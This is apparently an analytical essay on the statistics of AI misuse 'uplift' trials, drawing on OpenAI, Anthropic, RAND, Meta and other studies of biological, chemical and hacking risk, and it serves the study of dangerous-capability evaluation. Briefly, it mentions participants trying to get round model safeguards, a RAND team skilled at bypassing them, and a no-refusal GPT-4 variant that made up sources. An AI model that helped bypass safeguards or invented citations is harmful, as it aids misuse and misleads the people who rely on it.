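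A ceiling effect hides experts' gains on any scale. If experts average 9 out of 10 without AI, AI can raise their average by at most one point, however much it improves their work. Anthropic had a similar problem when it asked experts to develop attack scenarios with Claude Mythos Preview. Experts can find credible routes to a catastrophe without help, so a feasible plan was little evidence that the model had contributed anything. Anthropic relied mainly on the experts' own ratings of how much the model had helped, which avoid the ceiling but are opinions rather than measurements of performance.

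Harder tasks would give experts room to improve, but novices might then all fail, and if each group had a different task, their gains could not be compared. One remedy is to give both groups the same tasks, ranging from easy to very hard, so that both have room to improve. Recording the time taken also helps, because experts who would all have succeeded without AI can still finish sooner with it.

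The risk difference is usually the most useful measure for a safety decision, because multiplying it by the number of people who might attempt the task gives the number of extra successes. Researchers have to choose it deliberately, because the standard regression models for pass-or-fail outcomes compare odds ratios. A team that accepts its software's default may report that novices gained more even though experts had twice as many extra successes per 100 people.

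### OpenAI's experts and students

In the GPT-4 study, experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points and students' by 0.25. With only 25 people in each cell, this is weak evidence that AI helps experts more. If the experts' gain was just significant in a one-sided test, its standard error was about 0.52 points. If the students' scores varied about as much, the 0.63-point difference between the gains has a 95% interval from roughly −0.8 to +2.1, so students may well have gained as much as experts, or more.

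The two groups also received different treatments, because only the experts had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI observed that students spent a non-trivial amount of time trying to get around the ordinary model's safeguards. A text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. If each refusal had removed the benefit of one conversation and nothing else had differed, a gain of 0.88 would have fallen only to about 0.8. But the experts' version also wrote longer lists, for instance 18 items where the ordinary one gave 10, and was more willing to cite sources, some of which it made up.

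Familiarity with language models could also have helped the students, about half of whom used them every day, while very few experts did. OpenAI found no link between this experience and accuracy, but cautions that the numbers were too small for a firm conclusion. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25, and it declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

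OpenAI could have separated expertise from the choice of model by randomising the people in each group, experts and students, to the web alone, the ordinary GPT-4 or the version without refusals. This would have taken 150 participants, with 25 in each of the six cells. OpenAI could then have compared experts and students who had the same model, but the trial would still have detected only very large differences in their gains. Randomisation also could not show that expertise caused a difference between the groups, because nobody can assign people to have a PhD. Experts are also older than students, for example, and may work differently.

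OpenAI reports that on two of the five tasks, GPT-4 brought students up to the level of experts working without it. In Scale AI's study, novices with AI beat experts without it on three of four benchmarks. These results show the level novices reach with AI, but the comparisons leave out experts with AI, who may have gained just as much.

### What developers' trials with specialists have found

Most published trials that test recent models with trained scientists come from Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies in July 2025 and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan.

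Anthropic's system cards do not use the word "expert" consistently. Participants in its trials usually have a doctorate in biology or chemistry but no experience with weapons. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 calls such people experts, while the card for Claude Mythos 5 calls a similar group of chemists non-experts.

| Model and task | People with the model | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
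| Claude Opus 4.5, written virus protocol | 10 | 11 with the web only | Average score 1.97 times the control arm's |
| Claude Opus 4.6, novel biological workflows | Part of a group of 20 | The rest, with the web only | About twice the control arm's score |
| Claude Mythos Preview, written virus protocol | 12 | 6 with the web only, 10 with Opus 4.6 | Significantly better than the web only |
| Claude Mythos 5, novel chemical agents | 7 | 3 with the web only | "Significant uplift" |

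The 1.97 figure is a ratio of average scores, so it does not mean that twice as many people succeeded. Anthropic compared it with ratios of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but those came from earlier trials, each with its own control arm. The Opus 4 groups had two days for the task and the Opus 4.5 groups had four.

Anthropic had registered a ratio above 2 as an important sign of growing capability, and 1.97 fell just short. A trial of 21 people is too small to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale, the interval for the ratio would run from about 1.4 to 2.7. The ratio is also uncertain because the Opus 4.5 card gives the AI arm's average score as 0.668, while Anthropic's later card for Opus 4.6 lists it as 0.61. If the control arm's score was the same in both cards, the lower average would reduce the ratio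 to 1.8.

The protocols also had 18 points at which a mistake would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic's original limit for concern was an average below 4.5 such failures. For Opus 4.6 it lowered the limit to 1.8, on the grounds that this better reflected the difficulties of carrying out a protocol. The stricter limit may well be right, since a single critical failure is enough to ruin the work. But it changed the result for Mythos Preview, whose users later averaged 4.3 failures, which would have been a concern under the original limit but not under the new one.

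The Mythos Preview trial had 28 participants. It is sometimes described as having 33, but that count includes five runs in which the model worked without a person. The 10 people with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, the same figure as in the earlier Opus 4.6 system card, so Anthropic probably reused that group's results. If so, participants were not randomly assigned to the older or newer model.

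None of these trials included novices doing the same task, so none can show whether specialists gain more. Comparing the ratio of 1.97 with one from a trial of novices would not help, because the task, the time allowed and the control arm's score would all differ.

### Specialists against generalists, all with AI

Anthropic has compared people with different levels of expertise in a series of planning exercises. In the Mythos 5 exercise, six biologists with doctorates each worked with someone skilled in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that access to the model had "nullified the difference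 in specialist knowledge".

The evidence for that is thin. If all six pairs were equally good, generalist pairs would take the top two places 20% of the time by chance. Every pair also had the model, so the exercise has only two of the four cells that an interaction test needs. It lacks generalists and specialists working without AI. Perhaps the task rewarded broad planning more than knowledge of one disease, and generalists would have done just as well against specialists if neither group had AI.

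When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1, with two specialist teams and three generalist ones, the specialists came out slightly ahead. But graders could not reliably tell which submissions came from specialists, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that generalists largely overcome the gap, while specialists keep a modest edge because they notice technical problems that the model misses. This is plausible, but with six teams in the first exercise and five in the second, chance would often change which group came out ahead.

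Mowshowitz (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026) quotes similar results from the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. A team of specialists in phages (viruses that infect bacteria) wrote the highest-rated report. Of the 16 people who worked on that scenario, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Such self-reports cannot replace a control arm because they can be wrong, as those of METR's programmers were. Mowshowitz accepts that this model probably did not cross Anthropic's threshold, but doubts that the method would detect a model that does.

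Anthropic relies on these exercises to make decisions. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, most of the argument that the model stays below the higher of two chemical and biological risk thresholds depends on weaknesses that people found while working with it. With only a handful of teams, a real improvement in the model could easily be mistaken for a better set of participants.

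### Hacking trials

Experts and novices should be easier to compare in cyber research, because the work needs only a computer and companies employ many security specialists. In 2024 Meta tested its Llama 3 model with 62 of its employees, 31 experienced in offensive security and 31 novices. Each person first attempted a hacking challenge using only the web, then a different one of similar difficulty using both the web and Llama 3. Neither group showed a significant uplift.

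The model is long out of date, but the design shows how a comparison of groups can go wrong. The AI challenge always came second, so any benefit from practice would look like uplift. Novices probably learn more from a first attempt than professionals do, which would make the model appear to help novices more. Randomising the order would have removed this bias. The trial was also small for this comparison. If each person's two scores had a correlation of 0.5, the trial could reliably have detected only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations or larger between the groups' gains.

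The hacking trial that AISI paid for also reported results by skill. If half of its 157 participants were novices, it would have 80% power to detect a difference between the groups' gains only if that difference were about 40 percentage points or more. A significant gain in only one group would be very weak evidence about which group benefits more.

### Whom should researchers test?

Novices are worth testing because they far outnumber people with biology doctorates, so even a small increase in novices' success rate could produce more attackers than a large increase among specialists. Specialists are worth testing because they are already close to success and because past attackers have often had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, employed people with science degrees, and the FBI concluded that a senior biodefence researcher sent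 the anthrax letters of 2001.

Both arguments concern the number of people who would try multiplied by the risk difference. If 1,000 novices and 10 trained biologists would attempt an attack, AI would add one success by raising the novices' success rate from 0 to 0.1%, and another by raising the biologists' rate from 5% to 15%.

In this example the two effects are equally dangerous, but the effect on biologists is much easier to detect. A trial would need about 3,000 novices with AI to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, whereas about 140 biologists per arm would give 80% power to detect the rise from 5% to 15%. Recruiting 280 biologists would be expensive, but no developer will put 3,000 novices through a laboratory course. This favours testing people with some training, even if novices account for half the danger.

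People who favour expert trials also argue that such trials give earlier warning, because someone who knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer should be able to use a model's new abilities before a beginner can. Anthropic's tests provide some support for this. In the chemical evaluation of Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that people with more expertise got more capability out of the model. With Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught errors that others carried forward.

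Other observations suggest the opposite. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded that it helps most where the user knows least, although one warned that people may not notice errors outside their own field. In the virus-protocol trial, the model working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures and the biologists using it averaged 4.3. If that holds more widely, a novice who copies the model's protocol will do about as well on paper as a biologist using the model, and will have gained more from it. Experts may therefore not be the first to gain uplift in written planning. They are more likely to be first in laboratory work, where the model cannot supply the manual skill and a specialist already has it.

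Safety thresholds settle part of the dispute because they specify which users they cover. The lower of Anthropic's two thresholds concerns help for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The higher one concerns whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. A trial of complete beginners is poor evidence about the higher threshold, since their failure would not show what such a team could do. It can also mislead about the lower one if the beginners know less than the people that threshold describes.

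### The missing laboratory trial

The largest gap is in laboratory work. As of mid-2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial that gave AI to some experienced biologists and withheld it from others. The Active Site and Los Alamos trials recruited novices, and the exercises in Anthropic's later system cards were all done on paper. Anthropic supports longer-term studies of laboratory skill and tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people gain through practice and rarely write down. These studies may help fill the gap.

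An expert trial would need a different design from Active Site's. Biologists range from recent graduates to people with decades of lab experience, so two small arms could easily differ in experience. A better design would have each scientist do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, and would measure how long each task takes. If participants' results on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, this design needs a quarter as many participants as one with separate arms.

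Thirty scientists might be enough if each did one task with AI and one without. If people's times typically differ from the average by a factor of about 1.6, and their times on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.6, the trial would have 80% power to detect a reduction of about 20% in time. The tasks would have to be similar in difficulty but different enough that people could not reuse what AI had taught them on the first.

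Adding 30 novices would allow a comparison between the groups, but a much less precise one. If AI made no difference to the novices' times, it would have to cut the experts' times by about 28% for the trial to have the same power to detect the difference between the groups. This assumes that the novices finish. If most ran out of time, as they did on the harder tasks in the Active Site trial, their times would be a poor measure of how much AI had helped them.

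## What does a null or small result rule out?

A trial can fail to reach significance either because AI made no important difference or because the trial was too small to detect the difference it made. An early RAND study shows how hard it can be to tell which happened.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024) describes an exercise in which teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, a second had the internet and a chatbot called LLM A, and a third had the internet and a different chatbot, LLM B. The RAND report does not name the models, which dated from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person.

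Four experts in biology and four in security marked each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), and discussed their marks before finalizing them. A plan's viability score was the square root of the product of its biology and security marks, so a low mark in either reduced the score. Plans averaged 3.5 without AI and 3.3 with it.

| Compared with the internet alone | Teams | Difference in viability | p value | 95% confidence interval |
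|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model | 8 and 4 | −0.22 | 0.64 | −1.25 to +0.80 |
| LLM A | 4 and 4 | +0.12 | 0.87 | −1.8 to +2.0 |
| LLM B | 4 and 4 | −0.56 | 0.25 | −1.6 to +0.5 |

The study doesn't give confidence intervals, but readers can calculate them from the team scores it reports. The intervals are wide because each team produced one plan, so the trial had only 12 results from 36 participants.

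The data are hard to reconcile with an average gain across the two models of more than about 0.8 points. Smaller gains are consistent with the data, and 0.8 points is nearly one standard deviation of the teams' scores. An attacker who could choose would use the better model, and the interval for LLM A alone reaches two points. A gain that large would have raised the average plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5, about halfway between "several modest flaws" and "only minor flaws" on RAND's scale.

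Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, writing that it could have detected a change of about 1.0 and that detecting 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. Both figures are optimistic. The smallest observed difference that would have been significant is roughly 1.0, so a true gain of that size would have reached significance only about half the time. The study had 80% power only for true gains of about 1.4 or more. Even with 120 teams, the chance of detecting a true difference of 0.22 would be about one in three.

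The result also applies only to models with their safeguards on. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users turned to ordinary searches instead. Partway through, RAND added a team skilled at getting round safeguards, and its plan scored 5.24, the highest of all. But this was only one team, and its plan did not go through the discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attribute the team's success mainly to careful reading of the academic literature. Two other added teams, with little knowledge of biology or chatbots, scored 2.12 and 1.25 even with AI. Differences between teams were evidently larger than any average effect of the chatbots, which is a reason to recruit many more teams.

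Mouton and colleagues conclude that planning a biological attack was "beyond the capability frontier" of the models of summer 2023, but also that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The scores support only the second, much weaker conclusion. The first relies partly on chat logs, in which the researchers saw no output that gave a meaningful advantage over the internet.

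Walsh objected that RAND had tested planning but drew a conclusion about the risk of an attack. He also pointed out that the same difference in scores could have been significant with many more participants. In RAND's case, though, a significant difference would have been evidence that chatbots made plans worse.

The 2024 null result also comes from two models from 2023, so it should not be used as evidence about current ones. In a later RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that flawed assessments may have created a false sense of security. They rely on historical cases and did not run a new trial, so their paper does not overturn the 2024 result.

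### No evidence of an effect, or evidence of no important effect

Medical statisticians have objected for decades to treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, object to calling non-significant trials "negative", because the word implies that the treatments do not differ. They describe a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference the researchers considered worthwhile. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

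Altman and Bland's other example of this mistake involves 24 trials of drugs that dissolve clots after a heart attack. Only five found a significant benefit. The combined data showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%, but doctors were slow to recognise this because most of the individual trials had looked negative.

Readers can avoid the mistake by looking at both ends of the interval before the p value. The Active Site trial's interval for the risk ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, leaves room for both a fourfold fall in the success rate and a 2.6-fold rise. Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. That correctly describes the 153 participants, but if a 2.6-fold increase counts as substantial, it is too strong as a claim about the models' true effect, because the interval does not rule out an increase of that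 size.

The same nine successes look more reassuring as a risk difference, with an interval from about −10 to +7 percentage points. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against an uplift of 10 points but poor evidence against a doubling, which would add fewer than 7 points to a rate of 6.6%. Whether the trial excluded an important uplift depends on how much uplift is considered important and on the scale used to measure it.

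### Testing whether the uplift is small enough

A trial can show that an effect is smaller than a stated size, but not that it is exactly zero. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual method. Researchers choose a lower and an upper bound, for instance −10 and +10 points, and run two one-sided tests. The first checks whether the data would be surprising if the true effect were at or below the lower bound, and the second checks whether they would be surprising if it were at or above the upper bound. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researchers conclude that the effect lies between the bounds. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval fits inside them.

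Misuse research needs only the upper bound on the effect, since a model that makes attackers less capable is not a concern. The test then resembles a non-inferiority test, which drug researchers use to show that a cheaper medicine is not worse than the standard one by more than a fixed margin. In an uplift trial, the web corresponds to the cheaper medicine, AI corresponds to the standard one, and the margin is the smallest effect of concern.

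Suppose a developer sets that margin at 10 percentage points and runs a trial with 300 people per arm. Sixty succeed with the web alone (20%) and 66 with AI (22%), a difference of 2 points. The standard error is

√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 300 + 0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.033

The observed difference is 8 points, or about 2.4 standard errors (8 ÷ 3.3), below the margin. If the true uplift were 10 points, a result this low would occur less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008), so the developer can reject an uplift of 10 points or more. The upper limit is 2 + 1.64 × 3.3, or about 7.5 points, which also rules out an uplift of 10.

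With 50 people per arm and almost the same success rates (10 and 11 successes), the standard error is 8.1 points, the upper limit is about 15 points, and the p value against the 10-point margin is 0.16. In both trials the difference is 2 points and far from significant in the ordinary test, but only the larger trial is evidence that the uplift is below 10 points.

Lakens points out that using the ordinary test and the equivalence test together can lead to several outcomes, and that reporting "no significant difference" does not distinguish between them. The table shows these outcomes for an equivalence margin of 10 points.

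| Interval for the uplift | Ordinary test | What the developer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to +7 points | Not significant | Any uplift is below the margin |
| +2 to +8 | Significant | There is uplift, but less than the margin |
| +4 to +22 | Significant | There is uplift, perhaps above the margin |
| +12 to +25 | Significant | The uplift is above the margin |
| −7 to +27 | Not significant | Undetermined |

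*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* counts uplift as material only if it is statistically significant and of meaningful size. The study confirmed material uplift in the radiological domain but not in the chemical, biological or nuclear domains. If its 527 teams were spread evenly, the comparison of plans written from scratch could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more in each domain. Without an upper limit on the uplift in each of the other three domains, readers cannot tell whether it was small or merely unconfirmed.

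Whether RAND's scores pass the test depends on the margin. A test against an average gain of 1 point gives p = 0.01, which excludes a gain that large, but a test against half a point gives p = 0.07, which does not. RAND named no margin beforehand, and anyone who picks one now, knowing the results, can pick the one that gives the answer they want. To prevent this, Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, insist that researchers set the margin before they collect data. They also want a study to have enough power to detect an effect as large as the margin if there is one, and to exclude it if there isn't.

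If a trial had 80% power to detect a 10-point effect and found nothing significant, it does not follow that the effect is probably below 10 points. Researchers sometimes argue this way, but the argument ignores the observed difference. Harms and Lakens call it the "power approach" and note that equivalence tests have replaced it. With 290 people per arm, a trial has 80% power to detect a rise in the success rate from 20% to 30%. If 58 people succeed without AI and 77 with it, the difference is about 6.5 points and not significant (p = 0.06), but the one-sided upper limit is about 12 points.

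Lakens suggests that researchers with no practical reason to prefer a particular margin use the smallest effect their study has enough power to detect. That may be sensible in psychology, but in misuse research it would reward developers for running small trials, because the fewer people they recruited, the more uplift they could dismiss as unimportant. A developer with 25 people per arm could set its margin at about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

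The sample needed depends on how close the true effect is to the margin. With a 20% base rate, a 10-point margin and 80% power, a developer needs about 200 people per arm if the model adds nothing. If the model adds 5 points, the developer needs about 860 per arm, because the trial has to distinguish 5 points from 10 instead of 0 from 10. A trial planned on the assumption that the model adds nothing will often be inconclusive if the model helps a little.

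### When nobody succeeds

Some trials end with no successes in the AI arm. If the true success rate is p, the chance that all n participants in that arm fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3 ÷ n, the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with the data. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators use it to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had.

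| Participants, none of whom succeeded | Rule of three | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 25 | 12% | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |

If 25 people with AI all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 12%, or one person in eight, by the rule of three (3 divided by the sample size). *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule only for samples above 30, and it is quite inaccurate with five people.

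The limit applies to the success rate with AI, and uplift over the web cannot exceed that rate. But the limit does not apply to the risk ratio. If nobody succeeds in either arm, AI might still have raised the rate from 0.1% to 10%, and this hundredfold increase would not be visible in the data.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises readers who see "no events" to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked. The same questions apply to uplift trials. A limit of 12% after a one-day task covers only what people can do in one day, and an attacker with months to spend on the same task may be much more likely to succeed.

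### How far should a null result move a reader?

A reader who suspected that a model gives uplift should become less confident after a null result, but how much less depends on the trial's power. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after the trial = odds before × (chance of a null result if the effect exists ÷ chance of a null result if there is no effect)

For a test at the 5% level, the chance of a null result is 1 minus the power if the effect is real and 95% if there is no effect. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the factor by which a null result multiplies the odds that the effect is real rather than absent. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, so its null result multiplies the odds of such an effect by 0.64 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.67. With 90% power, the multiplier would have been 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.11.

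| Power to detect the suspected effect | Multiplier | A belief of 50% falls to | A belief of 20% falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 46% | 17% |
| 36% | 0.67 | 40% | 14% |
| 73% | 0.28 | 22% | 7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 10% | 3% |

For simplicity, each row of the table compares only two possibilities, no effect and an effect of one stated size. Someone who thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to double the odds of success or do nothing should still put the chance of doubling at about 40% after the Active Site trial. The third row is for the same trial, but with an odds ratio of 3 as the stated effect. The power to detect a very small effect is barely above 5%, so a null result hardly changes how likely such an effect is.

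These multipliers use only the fact that the result was not significant. The counts give more information, because a trial in which the AI arm did slightly worse is stronger evidence against uplift than one that just missed significance. Four successes with AI and five without multiply the odds that the true odds ratio is 2 by about 0.42, and the odds that it is 3 by about 0.16. This is evidence against a large effect on finishing the core tasks, but the person who began at 50% should still think there is about a 30% chance that AI doubled the odds.

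Evidence from separate null results accumulates slowly. Null results from five independent trials with 20% power each multiply the odds by about 0.42, as much as the single Active Site result does. This holds only if the reader has seen all the trials, including any with significant results, and the trials shared no fault, such as a model that refused to help.

### How much evidence should a claim of uplift need?

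Kelly and colleagues recommend a significance threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about what AI does. They argue that early studies set precedents for a young field, that researchers have many choices in how they analyse their data, and that deployment decisions depend on the results. They would relax the threshold for direct replications and for pre-registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

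The case for a strict significance threshold is strongest when real effects are rare. Suppose 1,000 trials each test a different model, 100 of the models give real uplift, and every trial has 80% power. At the 5% level, the trials would produce 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so more than a third of the positives would be false. At p below 0.005, with enough extra participants to keep the power at 80%, they would produce only four or five false positives. Each false positive can keep a useful tool from biologists. Kelly and colleagues also cite evidence that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals.

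Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want researchers to "invert the usual priorities of behavioral science". They consider it worse to overlook a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe than to raise a false alarm. They would keep the 5% significance level, plan for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern, and require an equivalence test before anyone treats a non-significant result as reassuring. The best argument for their position is that a false alarm is easier to correct. A developer can lift an unnecessary restriction after a second trial, but it cannot undo an attack or recall model weights that people have downloaded.

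The table compares sample sizes for a 20% base rate and a 10-point effect of concern. The first four rows use two-sided tests to detect a 10-point uplift. The last two use a one-sided test to rule out an uplift that large, assuming the true uplift is zero.

| Aim | Power | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Show uplift, p < 0.05 | 80% | 290 |
| Show uplift, p < 0.005 | 80% | 490 |
| Show uplift, p < 0.05 | 95% | 480 |
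| Show uplift, p < 0.005 | 95% | 730 |
| Exclude a 10-point uplift, p < 0.05 | 80% | 200 |
| Exclude a 10-point uplift, p < 0.05 | 95% | 350 |

Each proposal adds about 200 people per arm to a conventional trial, which Kelly and colleagues would use to avoid false positives and Vaccaro and colleagues would use to avoid false negatives. Satisfying both takes 730 people per arm. If a team adopts the stricter limit without recruiting more people, power falls from 80% to 50% in a trial with 290 people per arm. With 50 per arm it falls to 5%, so the trial would miss a real 10-point uplift 19 times in 20.

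Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning to detect a fivefold improvement in performance, a surprisingly lenient example of an effect of concern. The Active Site interval ends at 2.62, so by that standard the trial excluded any uplift worth worrying about. A large enough trial of a model that truly tripled the success rate would do the same. A fivefold rise is also impossible when more than 20% of the control arm succeeds. High power to detect a fivefold effect does little for safety if a much smaller effect should cause concern.

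### Who has to prove what?

A developer that treats every non-significant result as permission to release a model requires those who suspect danger to prove it. Altman and Bland accept that doctors should usually reject a new treatment until there is evidence for it, but they doubt that a lack of evidence justifies inaction on questions of public health. A developer could instead assume that a model gives important uplift until a trial rules that out.

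The choice matters most for small trials. In the invented trial, with 50 people per arm, a 20% base rate and a 10-point margin, a model that adds 10 points would produce no significant result about 80% of the time. If the developer instead had to show that the uplift was below 10 points, that model would pass only 5% of the time. But a model that adds nothing would pass only about a third of the time, so most of the harmless models would face unnecessary restrictions. Larger trials would make this less common, so a developer that wants to release its model would have a reason to pay for them, which it doesn't have under the usual rule.

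Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, without a formal test. It released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, although it had not determined that the model required them. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on important evaluations, and Anthropic said it could "no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with a basic scientific background. The company has since moved away from simply ruling a capability in or out. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk.

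A serious weakness of reversing the burden of proof is that running a trial badly makes it easier to exclude an effect. Contamination, refusals, untrained participants and a task that is too hard all push the measured difference towards zero. If the task is so hard that only 1% of each arm succeeds, 50 people per arm are usually enough to exclude a 10-point uplift, but the result doesn't show whether AI would help with easier tasks.

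A null or small result is reassuring only if the trial could have detected uplift. One way to check is to add a third arm in which an expert coaches novices. Researchers should also report how many people in each arm used AI, and should analyse the participants who kept to their assigned condition alongside the intention-to-treat result, which counts everyone in the arm they were assigned to. Intention-to-treat is cautious when the aim is to show an effect, because participants who ignore the chatbot make the arms look more alike. It is less cautious when the aim is to rule out an effect, because the same similarity can hide real uplift.

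Kelly and colleagues' threshold of p < 0.005 suits a published claim that AI gives people a new ability, because others will cite that claim for years. It is a poor rule for releasing a model, because failing to reach it is very weak evidence of safety. For a release decision, it is better to check whether the upper limit of the interval lies below the smallest effect of concern. How strictly to apply this test depends on what happens to a model whose result is undetermined. If the model gets stronger safeguards that most users never notice, wrongly restricting a harmless model does little harm, and the developer can reasonably bear the burden of proof. If the model cannot be released at all, the same mistake does far more harm, and a second, larger trial is usually a better response than a ban.

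## What can a measured effect say about marginal risk?

Before a developer can show that a model's uplift is below the smallest effect of concern, it has to choose that figure. The choice depends on how much harm a given gain in a trial would lead to outside it. For one kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is

expected harm = number of people who try × chance that each succeeds × harm from a successful attack

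The marginal risk of a model is the difference between the expected harm with the model and without it. Expected harm depends on how many people attempt an attack, how likely they are to succeed, and how much harm a successful attack causes. AI can change all three. More people may try if a chatbot makes an attack look feasible, and a capable model might help someone cause more harm. Uplift trials measure neither of these effects, because the researchers recruit the participants and set the task. They measure only the chance of success, and usually only for part of the attack.

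Suppose an attack has three steps, and people who try it have a 10% chance of completing the first, 5% the second and 20% the third. Their overall chance is 0.1%. A trial of the second step finds that AI doubles success there, from 5% to 10%. That result is consistent with very different changes in the overall chance. If nothing else changes, the overall chance doubles to 0.2%. But people who needed AI to get past the second step may be worse at the third. If only 5% of them complete it, the overall chance rises to 0.125%. If they are as good at the third step as everyone else, and AI also raises success at the first step from 10% to 13% and at the third from 20% to 26%, the overall chance rises to 0.34%.

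A risk ratio also leaves out how many people try and how often they succeed without AI. In every row of this table, AI doubles the success rate.

| People who try each year | Success rate without and with AI | Extra successes | People per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% and 0.2% | 1 in 100 years | about 23,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% and 0.2% | 1 a year | about 23,500 |
| 10 | 10% and 20% | 1 a year | about 200 |

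The scenarios in the last two rows are equally dangerous, but only the last is practical to test. At Active Site's average cost per participant, a trial with 23,500 people per arm would cost nearly $600 million. Even the effect in the first row may matter if the harm is large enough. If a successful attack would kill 100,000 people, one extra success in a century means 1,000 expected deaths a year. Nobody will measure such an effect directly, so risk modellers have to estimate it by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps, some of which can be measured in a trial.

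### How trials differ from the world

Each difference between a trial and a real attack can bias the estimate of uplift, and the direction of most of these biases depends on what AI does for people.

| In the trial | Outside it | Measured uplift is |
|---|---|---|
| An average over all participants | The most able few matter most | Too low if AI helps them most, too high if they need it least |
| One route to the goal | Attackers choose among several | Too low or too high, depending on the route |
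| Researchers supply the laboratory and materials | Attackers must obtain them | Too high, unless AI helps people obtain them |
| A deadline | Months or years | Too high if AI mainly saves time, too low if it removes obstacles |
| Paid volunteers | Motivated attackers who must hide | Too low or too high |
| Present skill with AI | Later skill | Too low |
| Models available at the time | Newer models | Too low |

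An average can hide a dangerous effect on a small group. If AI raises the success rate of the most resourceful 5% of people by 40 percentage points and does nothing for the rest, the average gain is 2 points, and a trial with a few hundred participants will probably miss it. Paskov and colleagues warn that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour rather than average effects.

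One of their interviewees also points out that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the others. A trial can also overstate the overall uplift. Suppose an attacker has two routes, with success rates of 4% and 1%, and AI raises only the second, to 6%. A trial of the first route would show no effect, and a trial of the second would show a sixfold increase. An attacker who always takes the better route goes from 4% to 6%, so the first trial understates the uplift and the second overstates it.

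Supplying the laboratory makes success more common in a trial than it would be outside. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* adds that people generally consider the virus in its trial simpler to build than influenza. If only one novice in twenty could set up a comparable laboratory, an uplift of 10 percentage points inside the trial would be half a percentage point outside it. The risk ratio would stay the same if the novices who could set one up were otherwise typical. If AI also helped people set up the laboratory, the trial would miss that part of its effect.

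Without a deadline, some of the Active Site participants who failed would have finished, and they could have come from either arm. If AI mainly saves time, the deadline exaggerates the uplift, because people without AI would eventually catch up. But AI may instead get people past problems that would otherwise have stopped them for good. In that case, more time would let more AI users finish, so the deadline makes the uplift look smaller than it is.

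It is just as hard to tell whether the difference in motivation makes an experiment overstate or understate AI's effect on real attackers. A determined attacker may learn to use AI better than a paid volunteer, but may also search the web more persistently and need AI less. Attackers, unlike volunteers, also have to work in secret, which probably lowers their success with or without AI.

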